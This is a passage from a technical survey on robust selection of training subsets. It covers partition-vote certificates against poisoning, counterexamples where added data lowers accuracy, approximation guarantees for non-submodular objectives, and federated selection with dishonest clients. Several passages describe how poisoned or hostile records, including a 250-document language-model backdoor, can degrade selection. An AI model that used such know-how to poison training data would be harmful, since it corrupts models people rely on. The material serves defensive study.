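Random subsets can provide a guarantee that does not depend on recognising poison. In a defence that Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, the owner assigns each record to one of q separate parts by a fixed rule that depends only on that record, trains one network on each part, and combines the networks' predictions by vote. A record that an attacker adds enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

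Suppose 250 networks vote, with 180 for the leading answer and 40 for the next. Each poisoned record can move at most one vote from the first answer to the second, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction therefore survives any 69 poisoned records, even if the attacker knows the defence and designs them freely.

Splitting the training data into parts leaves each network with little data. With q parts, the winning class leads by at most q votes, so no prediction can be certified against q/2 or more added records. Protection against 500 poisoned images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, would take more than 1,000 parts with fewer than 50 images each, or about five per class. Yang and colleagues count the loss of accuracy among the main drawbacks of such robust training methods. EPIC and cumulative entropy keep far more data for a single network, but they offer no certificate.

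Overlapping random subsets face a similar limit. If each network trains on k records drawn at random with replacement, the probability that its subset contains no poison is (1 − p)ᵏ. Replacing a share p of the pool with poison cannot change a prediction if the leading answer's share of the vote exceeds the next one's by more than

2[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]

These shares are averages over all possible random subsets, so the owner must train many networks to estimate them. For p = 0.1% and k = 100, the required lead is about 19 percentage points. For p = 1% and the same k, about 63% of the subsets contain poison, and no lead is large enough.

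An owner can combine this kind of vote with submodular selection by running greedy selection separately inside each part, using only the records in that part. Every poisoned record then still affects at most one vote, so the certificate holds. If greedy selection runs on the whole pool first, one poisoned record can change which honest records it chooses, and so alter many of the parts.

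## Why more data can hurt: where the assumptions fail for pooled sources

Facility location is monotone and submodular whatever the records contain, but the owner wants an accurate model. Let A(S) be the accuracy on new cases of a model trained on the subset S. A is not guaranteed to be monotone or submodular, and it can easily be neither when the data come from several sources.

### Two small counterexamples

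Suppose a simple model labels each new case by majority vote among the chosen records of the same kind. Half of the new cases are of kind a and half are of kind b. With one correctly labelled record of each kind, accuracy is 100%. Adding two a records with the same false label makes the majority wrong for kind a, and accuracy drops to 50%, so accuracy A is not monotone. Facility location computed from features alone does not change, because the subset already covered kind a.

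False labels can also break submodularity. If the subset starts with the two false a records and the b record, adding the first true a record gains nothing, because the false labels still outnumber the true one. Adding the second produces a tie and gains 25 percentage points. The marginal gain has grown as the subset grew, which cannot happen with a submodular function.

Honest data can also violate the assumption of diminishing returns. Suppose one clinic supplies only patients with a disease, another supplies only healthy people, and half of the new cases have the disease. A model trained on either source alone always predicts the one label it has seen, so it is right half of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained on both might reach 90% accuracy. Each source adds nothing by itself but adds 40 percentage points once the other is present, so a model owner who tried them one at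 a time would reject both.

### How closely a submodular score tracks accuracy

Maximising A directly would require a training run for every subset considered, so owners use a score that needs less compute. The crudest such score is the subset's size. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (Bilmes, Bhatt and Das, 2026) proves that common scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from the amount of training data, are submodular when used to score subsets. But these laws depend only on the number of records, so adding a record with a false label changes the score as much as adding one with a true label.

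They also tested several scores on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They trained the same type of network on many subsets, using the same amount of computation each time. Among subsets containing 10% of the images, facility location was a strong predictor of accuracy. The Vendi score, which measures variety and has a submodular logarithm, was a much weaker one. Accuracy rose with the Vendi score over a moderate range, then fell as the score neared its highest values. This fall had not appeared in earlier work because the score had not been maximised directly. Greedy selection maximises a score directly, so a score that looks reliable on ordinary subsets can fail on the subsets it selects.

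Some subsets with 5% of the images gave better accuracy than others with 20%, which shows that size is a poor guide to value. This is not a direct counterexample to monotonicity, which compares a subset with an enlarged version of itself. Nobody had poisoned the images, so the result for facility location is weak evidence of its reliability under attack.

Data valuation, which scores each record by its contribution to a model, faces the same problem. Data Shapley, the best-known method, averages a record's marginal gain over subsets of the other records. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) proves that selecting the records with the highest such scores achieves at least (1 − κ)² of the best attainable value, where κ is the curvature. This guarantee is a quarter of the best value at κ = 0.5 and zero at κ = 1. The proof assumes that the objective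 is monotone and submodular.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why validation accuracy may not fit that assumption. Records with similar strengths reduce one another's contributions, as submodularity requires, but records with complementary strengths can increase them. The paper also found that a training record sometimes made no difference to a given validation case, but rarely helped with that case in one subset and hurt in another. Some records are therefore consistently harmful for some cases, and whether they lower overall accuracy depends on how many other cases they help with.

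### When adding a hospital makes a model worse

Medical studies provide some of the clearest measurements, because researchers often pool records from several hospitals. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public collections of chest X-rays, with between 100,000 and 243,000 images each. They trained networks to predict one of nine labels, such as pneumonia, using either one collection or that collection plus a second. The 12 ordered pairs of collections and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

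The test images came from both collections in the pair, which should have favoured the larger training set. Compton and colleagues divided the images into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the label, and measured accuracy on the worst group. Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. When they cut the combined data to the size of the original collection, worst-group accuracy fell in 51%. Some of the benefit of adding a second hospital therefore came from having more images.

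They attribute the losses to a shortcut. About 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC collection have the pneumonia label, compared with 1.3% in NIH, so a network trained on both can lower its training error by recognising which hospital an image came from. This is easy, since even an 8-by-8-pixel patch from the centre of an image was enough to tell MIMIC and a second collection from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. But recognising the hospital doesn't help the network decide which of that hospital's patients are ill.

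A network that uses this shortcut should do better on ill patients from the hospital with more disease and healthy patients from the other, and worse on everyone else. That pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 comparisons where accuracy fell. A simpler effect may also have contributed: adding images with little disease can make a network less likely to predict disease overall. Consistent with this, losses tended to be larger when the added collection had relatively few cases of disease.

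One remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common in both collections. Balancing them this way improved on the unbalanced combination in 45 of the 47 comparisons, but in 14 of the 47, the original hospital's images alone were still at least as good. Of the 61 comparisons where the second collection had helped, balancing reduced accuracy in 26, probably because it discarded data.

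Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, found smaller effects in intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. Their models predicted which patients would die, and they measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. For one target hospital, they compared three ways of adding data from other hospitals. They ranked hospitals by how easily a classifier could tell their records from the target hospital's.

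| Training data | AUC at the target hospital |
|---|---|
| Target hospital only | 0.842 |
| Plus the three most similar hospitals | 0.855 |
| Plus the three least similar hospitals | 0.826 |
| Plus a mixture from all the others | 0.842 |

Each test set had only 400 patients, few of whom died, so differences this small are weak evidence on their own. The ranking was also a rough guide. Across all pairs of hospitals, its correlation with the change in AUC from training at one hospital and testing at another was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The type of model mattered too. For another target hospital, a neural network improved slightly even when data from the three least similar hospitals was added.

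The reasoning behind the ranking is that more data reduces random error, but data from elsewhere moves the training set away from the patients the model will serve. If 4,500 records at a distance of 0.5 from the target are added to 1,500 at a distance of 0.1, and the combined distance is an average weighted by the number of records, it is 0.4. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for a family of distance measures that do not average exactly this way. A larger distance raises a known upper limit on the model's error, though not necessarily the error itself.

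Adding a source can also raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added 1,000 from another. At one target hospital, every added source raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost every one lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing the source with the largest share of a group, the most records from that group, or the most similar records did not reliably improve accuracy for that group. The same source can therefore increase or reduce A, depending on which patients' accuracy A measures.

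### Kinds of training data that interfere

Language models show similar effects when developers mix different kinds of instruction data. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) generated eight types of question from the same 110 papers on motor control, fine-tuned models on mixtures of some types, and tested them on a type left out of the mixture. The whole study included 751 training runs.

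A 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions rose only from 20% to 22% after training on all seven other question types, but rose to 34% when three of those types were dropped. Questions asking for criticism of research methods did the most harm. Using them in place of an average type lowered accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and by nearly as much in a model from another company.

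Every mixture had 6,000 examples, so adding one type meant using fewer examples of the others. The results therefore show that accuracy is not monotone in the set of sources when the budget is fixed, but not that adding the same examples to an unchanged training set would reduce accuracy.

For the larger model, adding up a fixed positive or negative effect for each type explained 77% of the variation in accuracy. Including interactions between pairs of types raised this to 84%. A sum of fixed effects is submodular, because each type's effect is the same whatever else is included, but it is not monotone if some effects are negative. Monotonicity therefore failed more seriously than submodularity in this experiment.

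Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, found across 51 mixtures of five tasks that programming and mathematics reinforced each other, but programming and creative writing interfered. Interference also occurs between text and other media. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) includes a term that lets one kind of data reduce the effective amount of another.

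Coverage scores cannot represent such harm, because similarities are never negative. Siboni and Rostami tried choosing the types most similar to the target, but in four of eight cases this selected the type that harmed the target most. They also found that when a harmful type was present, changing only the order of the training examples could change accuracy, so A is not strictly a function of the subset in that case.

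### When junk stops doing harm

Whether extra data hurts also depends on the model and how long it trains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests five standard filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. It compares training on the whole sample with training on the part each filter kept, which was between 2% and 50%.

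The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without filtering, however long it trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filters. Larger models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did so even when these documents outnumbered the ordinary text several times over.

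This is good evidence that ordinary junk need not make accuracy fall, but the improvement requires much more computation, and an owner who selects k records to save computation is trying to use less. Mohri and colleagues also accept that someone could construct harmful data, such as false statements that look just like good text. They say only that they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. Size gives no general protection against deliberate poison, as Souly and colleagues found with backdoors.

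### Combining the scores of several sources

An owner who pools data from several hospitals may have a separate objective for each hospital, such as facility location on that hospital's reference records. Even if every objective is monotone and submodular, the combined score may not be.

*Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) states that a weighted average of submodular functions is submodular as long as no weight is negative. A record's gain under the average is the weighted average of its gains under the individual functions, so if none of those gains grows as the subset grows, their average does not either. The average is also monotone if all the functions are.

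The minimum would protect the hospital that the selection serves worst, but it is not submodular in general. Suppose hospital 1 values record x at 1 and record y at 0, hospital 2 does the reverse, and values add across records. The minimum is 0 for x or y alone but 1 for both together, so y adds more to the subset containing x than to the empty subset, which submodularity rules out.

The median has the same flaw, although owners might choose it because one false report cannot move it far. Adding a third hospital that gives both records a value of 0 shows this. With three hospitals, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest reports is the median, so it fails too.

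| Combined score | {x} | {y} | {x, y} | Submodular in general? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of hospitals 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Minimum of hospitals 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Median of all three hospitals | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Number of records, minus 1 if there are any | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

The minimum, median and maximum of monotone objectives are all monotone, but *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) notes that the maximum need not be submodular. The minimum of submodular functions need not be submodular either, but *Submodular and strongly submodular functions and diversities* (2026) states that a monotone submodular function remains submodular when capped at a constant. SATURATE relies on this when it caps each objective.

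The last row of the table is a difference between two submodular functions, which an owner might use to subtract expected harm from expected benefit. This form alone guarantees nothing, because any score, including A, can be written this way. *A submodular-supermodular procedure with applications to discriminative structure learning* (2012) proves that every set function is the sum of a submodular function and a supermodular one, and a supermodular function is the negative of a submodular function.

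### What penalties cost

As earlier examples showed, penalties can make a score non-monotone. Subtracting a fixed amount for each suspected record, or the similarity between each pair of chosen records, keeps the score submodular because the penalty for adding a record never shrinks as the subset grows. But once the subset covers everything, as {a₁, b₁, c} does in the six-record pool, adding a₂ lowers the score because it adds a penalty and no new coverage.

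The greedy algorithm can then do very badly. Suppose ten unrelated honest records are worth 1 each, and a hostile record is worth 1.1 but has a redundancy penalty of 1 with each honest record. Greedy picks the hostile record first. Each honest record then adds 1 but incurs a penalty of 1, so the score stays at 1.1, while the ten honest records alone would have scored 10. Stopping early does not help, because the first pick was the mistake.

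The owner could restore monotonicity by giving every record the same bonus, large enough to offset any loss. If all subsets have exactly k records, the bonus does not change which one is best, but greedy's approximation factor then applies to the score with bonuses included. Suppose no suspicion penalty exceeds 0.5 and the best ten records are worth 10 after penalties. A bonus of 0.5 per record raises this to 15. Greedy is then guaranteed at least 0.632 × 15, or about 9.5, which leaves 4.5 after subtracting the bonuses, or 45% of the best value instead of 63%. In the example with the hostile record, the bonus would have to be 8.9 per record, and the guarantee would disappear. Other algorithms have guarantees that do not require monotonicity.

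Subtracting a separate amount for each suspected record also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each record. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined effect of several poisoned records can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. The backdoor experiments by Souly and colleagues also suggest this, since 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor but 100 were not. An owner who measured each document separately might find no harm.

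A penalty that reflected such a threshold could also break submodularity. Suppose each poisoned record adds 1 to coverage, and the penalty is 0 until the subset has 250 of them and 50 from then on. The 249th poisoned record raises the objective by 1, the 250th lowers it by 49, and the 251st raises it by 1 again, because the backdoor is already in place. A greedy algorithm that only adds records that raise the objective would stop at 249. But if it had to fill its budget and ran out of honest records, it would add the 250th, and the penalty would not count against any poisoned record after that.

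## Guarantees that hold when the assumptions hold only partly

The greedy algorithm's guaranteed factor of 0.632 requires an objective that is exactly monotone and submodular. If the objective violates either property even slightly, the theorem no longer applies, although greedy may still work just as well. Researchers have therefore defined measures of how far an objective is from each property, and proved guarantees that weaken gradually as that distance grows.

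### Measuring the distance from each assumption

The submodularity ratio γ, which Das and Kempe introduced in 2011, compares what records gain one at a time with what they gain together. For a monotone objective, it is the largest number from 0 to 1 such that, for every subset S and every group T of other records,

Σ f(v | S) ≥ γ [f(S ∪ T) − f(S)], summed over every record v in T

If x and y are worth 1 each but 4 together, their separate gains add up to half their joint gain, so γ = 0.5. The ratio γ is 1 exactly when f is submodular.

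Two further numbers follow the gain of a single record. Generalised curvature α measures how much that gain can fall as the subset grows, and inverse curvature α̌ measures how much it can rise. They are the smallest numbers from 0 to 1 such that, whenever S ⊆ T and v is outside T,

f(v | T) ≥ (1 − α) f(v | S)

f(v | S) ≥ (1 − α̌) f(v | T)

If x and y are worth 3 each and 4 together, the gain from y falls from 3 to 1 once x is in the subset, so α = 2/3. In the earlier pair, the gain rises from 1 to 3, so α̌ = 2/3. For a monotone submodular f, α equals the curvature κ from the bait method, and α̌ is 0.

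Weak monotonicity m, which appeared in the guarantee of Lian and colleagues, has the formula

m = min f(T)/f(S), over all subsets S ⊆ T

*Using Partial Monotonicity in Submodular Maximization* (Mualem and Feldman, 2022) is the first systematic study of the monotonicity ratio m, the smallest fraction of its value that a set can keep when records are added to it. If a dataset has only two records, worth 1 each but 0.6 together, m = 0.6.

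| Value of x, of y and of both | γ | α | α̌ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 and 2 (unrelated) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 3 and 4 (overlapping) | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 and 4 (complementary) | 0.5 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 1 and 0.6 (interfering) | Not monotone | Not monotone | Not monotone | 0.6 |

### What remains of greedy's factor

A low γ weakens the second step of greedy's proof, because the individual gains of the best subset's records are then guaranteed to add up to only a fraction γ of the remaining gap in value. Each pick therefore closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k, and after k picks greedy reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. This fraction is 0.632 for γ = 1, 0.393 for γ = 0.5 and 0.095 for γ = 0.1. Bian, Zhou and Qian (2022) state in *Robust Subset Selection by Greedy and Evolutionary Pareto Optimization* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more in general.

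If the curvature α is also known, the factor can improve to (1 − e^(−αγ))/α. When α and γ are both 0.5, the factor is 0.44 instead of 0.39.

A low m weakens the first step, because adding greedy's records to the best subset may reduce that subset's value to m times what it was. Greedy then approaches only m times the best value, so its approximation factor is 0.632m.

### Oblivious-Greedy

None of this protects against removals. *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives* (Bogunovic and colleagues, 2018) gives a two-step algorithm, Oblivious-Greedy, that protects against them for monotone objectives, even those that are not submodular.

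1. Choose the ⌈βτ⌉ records with the highest individual values, where the owner sets β. This is the robust part.
2. Fill the rest of the budget greedily from the remaining records, as if the robust part did not exist. This is the greedy part.

With β = 1, this is the bait method. The theorem requires β > 1, so that some high scorers remain even if the adversary uses every removal on them.

The proof also uses the superadditivity ratio ν̌ and a number θ from 0 to 1. The ratio ν̌ is the minimum, over all subsets, of the subset's value divided by the sum of its records' individual values. The number θ limits how much value two disjoint groups A and B can gain by being combined: f(A) + f(B) ≥ θf(A ∪ B). If f is submodular, θ = 1.

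Let G₁ be the value of the greedy part before any removal, and let μ be the share of G₁ lost when the adversary removes records from that part. Three lower bounds then hold for the value that remains.

- It is at least (1 − μ)G₁, which is high when the greedy part has lost little.
- It is at least (β − 1)ν̌(1 − α̌)μG₁, which is high when the greedy part has lost a lot. At least (β − 1)τ high scorers survive, each worth at least as much on its own as any record removed from the greedy part. The factor ν̌ allows for overlap among the survivors, and 1 − α̌ allows for removed records that were worth more in combination than alone.
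- It is at least θ times the best value still attainable, minus the best value attainable without the robust part. This is high when most of the value lies in the robust part.

For example, suppose that every record has one exact duplicate and overlaps with nothing else, and that the objective is facility location. Then ν̌ = 0.5, α̌ = 0 and γ = θ = 1. Let k = 100, τ = 20 and β = 2.7, which gives 54 high scorers and 46 greedy picks. The stronger of the first two bounds is weakest at μ ≈ 0.54, where both guarantee 46% of G₁. The 46 greedy picks are worth at least 44% of the best 80 records outside the robust part, so the records left after the removal are worth at least 0.46 × 0.44, or about 20%, of those 80. The third bound covers the case where those 80 records are worth little. In the worst case, the combined guarantee is about 17% of the best value attainable with 80 records after the removal.

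The general theorem sets τ = ck, for a fixed share c, and lets k grow. It guarantees

θPQ/(1 + PQ)

where P = q/(1 + q), q = (β − 1)ν̌(1 − α̌), and Q = 1 − e^(−γ(1 − βc)/(1 − c)).

The theorem can cover removals proportional to k because the robust part has only βτ records. If βc is below 1, this part fits within the budget for every k and leaves a fixed share of the budget for greedy selection. PRo's robust part has extra logarithmic factors, so it would exceed the budget once k is large enough.

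In the example with duplicates, κ = 1, so the bait method's theorem guarantees only 0.632/21 = 0.03. If κ is 0.5, that theorem guarantees 0.39 for any τ, while Oblivious-Greedy's guarantee with ν̌ = 0.5 and a fifth of the subset removed is still 0.17. Oblivious-Greedy's newer guarantee therefore helps most when a few records are fully redundant but no large group is.

When τ grows more slowly than k/log k and β grows like log k, the factor approaches θ(1 − e^(−γ))/(2 − e^(−γ)). This limit does not depend on ν̌ or α̌, as long as ν̌ stays above 0 and α̌ stays below 1.

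| γ | Greedy, nothing removed | Oblivious-Greedy after removals, if θ = γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.387 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.141 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.009 |

*Resilient Non-Submodular Maximization over Matroid Constraints* proves a simpler guarantee, that its version of the bait method reaches at least (1 − C)³ of the best robust value for any monotone f and any number of removals. Here C, the total curvature, is the largest fraction by which the gain from adding a record to one subset can fall below the gain from adding the same record to another. With C = 0.1 the factor is 0.73, but with C = 2/3, as in both the overlapping and the complementary pair above, it is 0.04. If even one record adds nothing to some subset but is useful in another, C = 1 and there is no guarantee.

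### Experiments with removed features

Bogunovic and colleagues tested Oblivious-Greedy mainly on selecting features for a model rather than training records. In a simulated regression with 1,000 features, of which 100 mattered, they removed 10 or 30 of the selected features. Oblivious-Greedy had the best training error and test score of all the methods, including PRo and plain greedy. On handwritten digits, with 15 or 45 features removed, it clearly beat both greedy selection and choosing features by individual value. As more features were removed, greedy selection worsened so much that choosing by individual value did better.

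In another test, the task was to choose the measurement points that would most reduce a statistical model's uncertainty. Oblivious-Greedy again did better than both simpler methods, except when the points were nearly unrelated, in which case all three did about equally well.

These results are good evidence for the algorithm but barely test the theorem. The experiments used β = 1 or 0.5 because small values worked best in practice, but the guaranteed factor is 0 when β = 1. The experiments also used heuristic adversaries, so a worse removal may exist.

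For feature selection, the owner can calculate a lower bound on the ratios. If the fit, as a function of the model's coefficients, curves at least a certain amount in every direction and at most L times that amount, then γ, θ and ν̌ are all at least 1/L. But this bound can be low for ordinary data. With two standardised features whose correlation is 0.9, L is 1.9/0.1 = 19, so the bound on γ is about 0.05. For the measurement points, an earlier version of the paper gave bounds on the two curvatures, but the proof contained an error and Bogunovic and colleagues withdrew it.

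### Several objectives at once

An owner with one objective per hospital may want to raise the lowest objective value. SATURATE does this when all the objectives are submodular, but it needs to select more than k records. Bian and colleagues show when greedily maximizing the lowest value is good enough with k records, even if the objectives are not submodular.

The guarantee depends on whether the same records are useful for all the objectives. At each step, a candidate's gain in each objective can be written as a share of the best gain available in that objective. Each candidate has a lowest share across the objectives, and the correlation ratio φ is the largest of these lowest shares. With the smallest φ over greedy's steps and the smallest γ over the objectives, the approximation factor is 1 − e^(−φγ).

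In the earlier example, each of two hospitals gives a value of 1 to a record that is worthless to the other, so φ = 0 and greedy has no guarantee. If a third record is worth 0.6 to both hospitals, φ rises to 0.6 at the first step. If φ stays at 0.6 and the objectives are submodular, the guaranteed factor is 0.45.

This theorem gives no useful guarantee against removals when they are modeled as a minimum over many objectives, as in SATURATE. Whichever record is selected first has a gain of 0 in any objective that assumes the record is removed, so φ starts at 0.

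Bian and colleagues also propose EPORSS, a slower evolutionary search. It keeps a collection of subsets of different sizes, changes one of them at random, and discards any subset that another matches or beats on both size and lowest score. EPORSS reaches a similar factor within 2ek²n rounds on average, which is about 540 million for k = 100 and n = 10,000. In tests on choosing influential users in social networks, greedy was faster than SATURATE and competitive with it, and EPORSS found better subsets given more time. The objectives are submodular in the influence model they analyse, so γ was not what made the problem hard in those tests.

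### A score for which the guarantee nearly vanishes

*Robust Information Selection for Hypothesis Testing with Misclassification Penalties* (Bhargav, Sundaram and Ghasemi, 2025) calculates all these ratios for a realistic objective. A system chooses information sources, such as sensors, to identify an object, and an adversary may disable some of them. Each mistake has a penalty, and the score depends on the worst mistake that the remaining sources cannot rule out.

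Suppose the object is a drone, and the penalty is 0.51 for mistaking it for a bird and 0.49 for mistaking it for a plane. One source rules out the bird and another rules out the plane. The first source alone lowers the worst penalty by 0.02 and the second alone doesn't lower it, but together they lower it by 0.51. The separate gains add up to 4% of the joint gain, so γ is at most 0.04. The formula in the paper divides the smallest difference between penalties by the largest, which gives the same number here. If two penalties were equal, it would give 0.

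Bhargav and colleagues adapt Oblivious-Greedy to this problem. Their formulas guarantee about 0.00003 of the best value when there are 20 available sources, every type of object has penalties like these, a fifth of the chosen sources are disabled, and β = 2. They acknowledge that the guarantee can become arbitrarily small and propose changing the score instead.

The new score adds up the penalties of all the mistakes that remain possible. With this score, the two sources in the example gain 0.51 and 0.49 separately and 1 together. The score is submodular because each mistake counts only once, when a selected source first rules it out. The owner gives up direct control over the worst mistake but gets a much better guarantee.

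### When adding records can lower the score

For submodular objectives that are not monotone, a small change to the greedy algorithm helps considerably. At each step, Random Greedy finds the k records with the largest gains and adds one of them at random. If fewer than k records have a positive gain, it may add nothing. Mualem and Feldman prove that its approximation factor is 0.632m + 0.368(1 − m), where m is the objective's monotonicity ratio.

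| m | Greedy | Random Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.394 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.368 |

Random choice helps because no single record is certain to enter the subset and spoil it. In the earlier example with ten honest records worth 1 each and a hostile one worth 1.1 that cancels their value, greedy ends with a score of 1.1. With k = 10, Random Greedy has only a 10% chance of taking the hostile record at the first step. If it picks honest records in its first two steps, adding the hostile record would lower the score, so that record is no longer a candidate. The average score is about 5.5, compared with 10 for the best subset.

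The algorithm does not require the value of m, which Mualem and Feldman consider difficult to compute. They also treat the case without a budget, where keeping the whole pool has a factor of m and another standard algorithm reaches (2 + m)/4, which is better when m is below 2/3.

More complicated algorithms do better when m may be 0. *A (2√3 − 3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (Aggarwal and Du, 2026) guarantees about 0.464 of the optimum under a matroid constraint, which includes a plain budget and caps on each source. This is close to the limit for a plain budget, since *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* (2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 0.470 in that case.

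An owner who updates the subset as records arrive may want to limit how much it changes each time. Aggarwal (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization under a Cardinality Constraint*, proves that if the number of changes per arrival may not grow with k, the best possible approximation factor is 1/4, even for an algorithm that knows every future record. The matching algorithm comes within ε of 1/4, but for ε = 0.05 its bound allows 3,201 changes per arrival, enough to replace the whole subset when k = 1,350. An older method reaches only 0.172 but makes at most two changes per arrival.

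Deletion-robust core-sets also exist for non-monotone objectives. *Deletion Robust Non-Monotone Submodular Maximization over Matroids* gives an approximation factor of about 0.218 with repeated access to the pool and 0.106 in a stream, compared with 0.279 and 0.179 for monotone objectives. With repeated access, the random draws that protect against deletions also protect against harmful records, because any given record is unlikely to be drawn. In a stream, the algorithm may replace records many times, so it first discards each new record with a fixed probability.

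The factor of 0.218 depends on the best algorithm for selection without deletions, which had a factor of 0.385 at the time. With Aggarwal and Du's algorithm, the same formula gives about 0.24. As in the monotone case, the deletions must not depend on the random draws.

### Can an owner rely on these numbers?

The owner of a real pool rarely knows γ or m. The definition of γ covers every pair of disjoint subsets, and a pool of only 20 records has about 3.5 billion such pairs. Checking a sample of pairs can show that γ is low but not that it is high, because the sample may miss the worst pair. Curvature is easier to compute when f is known to be monotone and submodular. *Resilient Monotone Submodular Function Maximization* (2017) notes that the number of evaluations required is only proportional to n.

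The structure of some training-data scores gives a lower bound on γ. Chen and colleagues derive such a bound for choosing fine-tuning records whose combined gradient matches a target. In a test small enough to try every subset, the worst-case bound was 0.07, while greedy selection reached 99.99% of the best value on average, so the bound was correct but almost useless as a prediction. The accuracy of a trained model usually has no such structure, and γ is 0 in the example of the two clinics, where neither source helped until the other was present.

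The papers above do not study an attacker who targets the ratios, but the definitions imply that a few added records are enough to lower them. Suppose a pool has ten honest records worth 1 each, and their values add up, so γ = 1. A supplier then adds two records that are worth 0 separately and 1 together. The ratio of their separate gains to their joint gain is 0, so γ falls to 0 and greedy's guarantee disappears. Yet with k = 10, greedy still picks the ten honest records, which is the best choice.

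A low ratio does not show whether an attack has worked, and this applies to m too. In the Random Greedy example, the honest records alone are worth 10. If the hostile record is worth 0.1 instead of 1.1, the whole pool is worth 0.1, so m = 0.01, but greedy does not select the hostile record and still finds the best subset. With a value of 1.1, m is higher, at 0.11, but greedy gets only 11% of the best value.

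Facility location avoids part of this problem, because γ, θ and m stay at 1 and α̌ stays at 0 whatever a supplier adds. But a supplier can still lower ν̌. A group of 1,000 identical records is worth 1,000, while the individual values add up to a million, so ν̌ is at most 0.001. In the example with k = 100 and τ = 20, Oblivious-Greedy's guarantee would fall from 0.17 to below 0.001. The selection itself would also get worse, because each copy has an individual value of 1,000 and the robust part consists of the records with the highest individual values. If no honest record scored as high, copies of a single record would fill all 54 places in that part.

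## Federated selection with dishonest participants

When several hospitals want to choose images for a shared training set, they may agree on the candidates but not be willing to show one another their patients' data. In the federated version of the problem, all N clients and a server know the pool V of n records. Client i also has a private objective fᵢ, such as facility location summed over its own patients' images. The server looks for the k records with the highest average value:

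f(S) = (1/N) Σ fᵢ(S), summed over all clients

If every fᵢ is monotone and submodular, so is f. But the server cannot compute f and has to rely on what the clients report. A dishonest client can therefore distort the selection without adding any records to the pool.

### Working with probabilities instead of sets

Federated methods build up the selection in many small steps, which requires a way to score a partly made choice. The multilinear extension F gives each record v a probability x_v between 0 and 1, and takes the average value of a random subset that includes each record independently with its probability:

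F(x) = Σ f(S) · Π x_v · Π (1 − x_v)

The sum runs over all subsets S, the first product over the records in S, and the second over the remaining records. In the six-record pool (three a records, two b records and one c), suppose a₁ and a₂ each have probability 1/2 and every other record has probability 0. The random subset is empty with probability 1/4 and otherwise has value 3, so F = 3/4 × 3 = 2.25.

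The slope of F in the direction of a record is that record's expected marginal gain. Here it is 2 for b₁ but 0.75 for a₃, which adds something only when a₁ and a₂ are both absent. No slope is negative if f is monotone, and if f is submodular, slopes never increase as probabilities rise.

The continuous greedy algorithm starts with all probabilities at 0 and takes T small steps. Each step adds 1/T to the probabilities of the k records with the largest slopes. *Submodular Function Maximization via the Multilinear Relaxation and Contention Resolution Schemes* (2011) credits this algorithm to Vondrák. The algorithm's approximation factor approaches 0.632 even with caps on each source, where ordinary greedy guarantees only one half.

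Pipage rounding then turns the probabilities into a subset. It repeatedly takes two records with fractional probabilities and shifts probability from one to the other until one of them reaches 0 or 1, choosing the direction at random so that each record's overall chance of selection stays the same. In the example, it always selects exactly one of a₁ and a₂, for a value of 3 instead of 2.25. *A Sharp Barrier of Consistent Submodular Maximization* (2026) proves that the expected value never falls below F(x). The procedure uses only the probabilities and k, so the server can do the rounding without knowing any client's objective.

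### One round of Federated Continuous Greedy

Rafiey (2024), in *Decomposable Submodular Maximization in Federated Setting*, adapts this algorithm to private objectives. Each round has four steps.

1. The server sends the current probabilities to the clients.
2. Each client estimates every record's expected gain under its own objective, using random subsets.
3. The client sends back a vote, which lists the k records with the largest expected gains.
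4. The server averages the votes and adds 1/T of the average to the probabilities.

With k = 2, four clients might vote for {a, b}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The average vote is 0.75 for both a and b, and 0.5 for c. If T = 100, the probabilities of a and b each rise by 0.0075, and that of c rises by 0.005. As a and b become more likely, their expected gains shrink, and later votes shift to other records.

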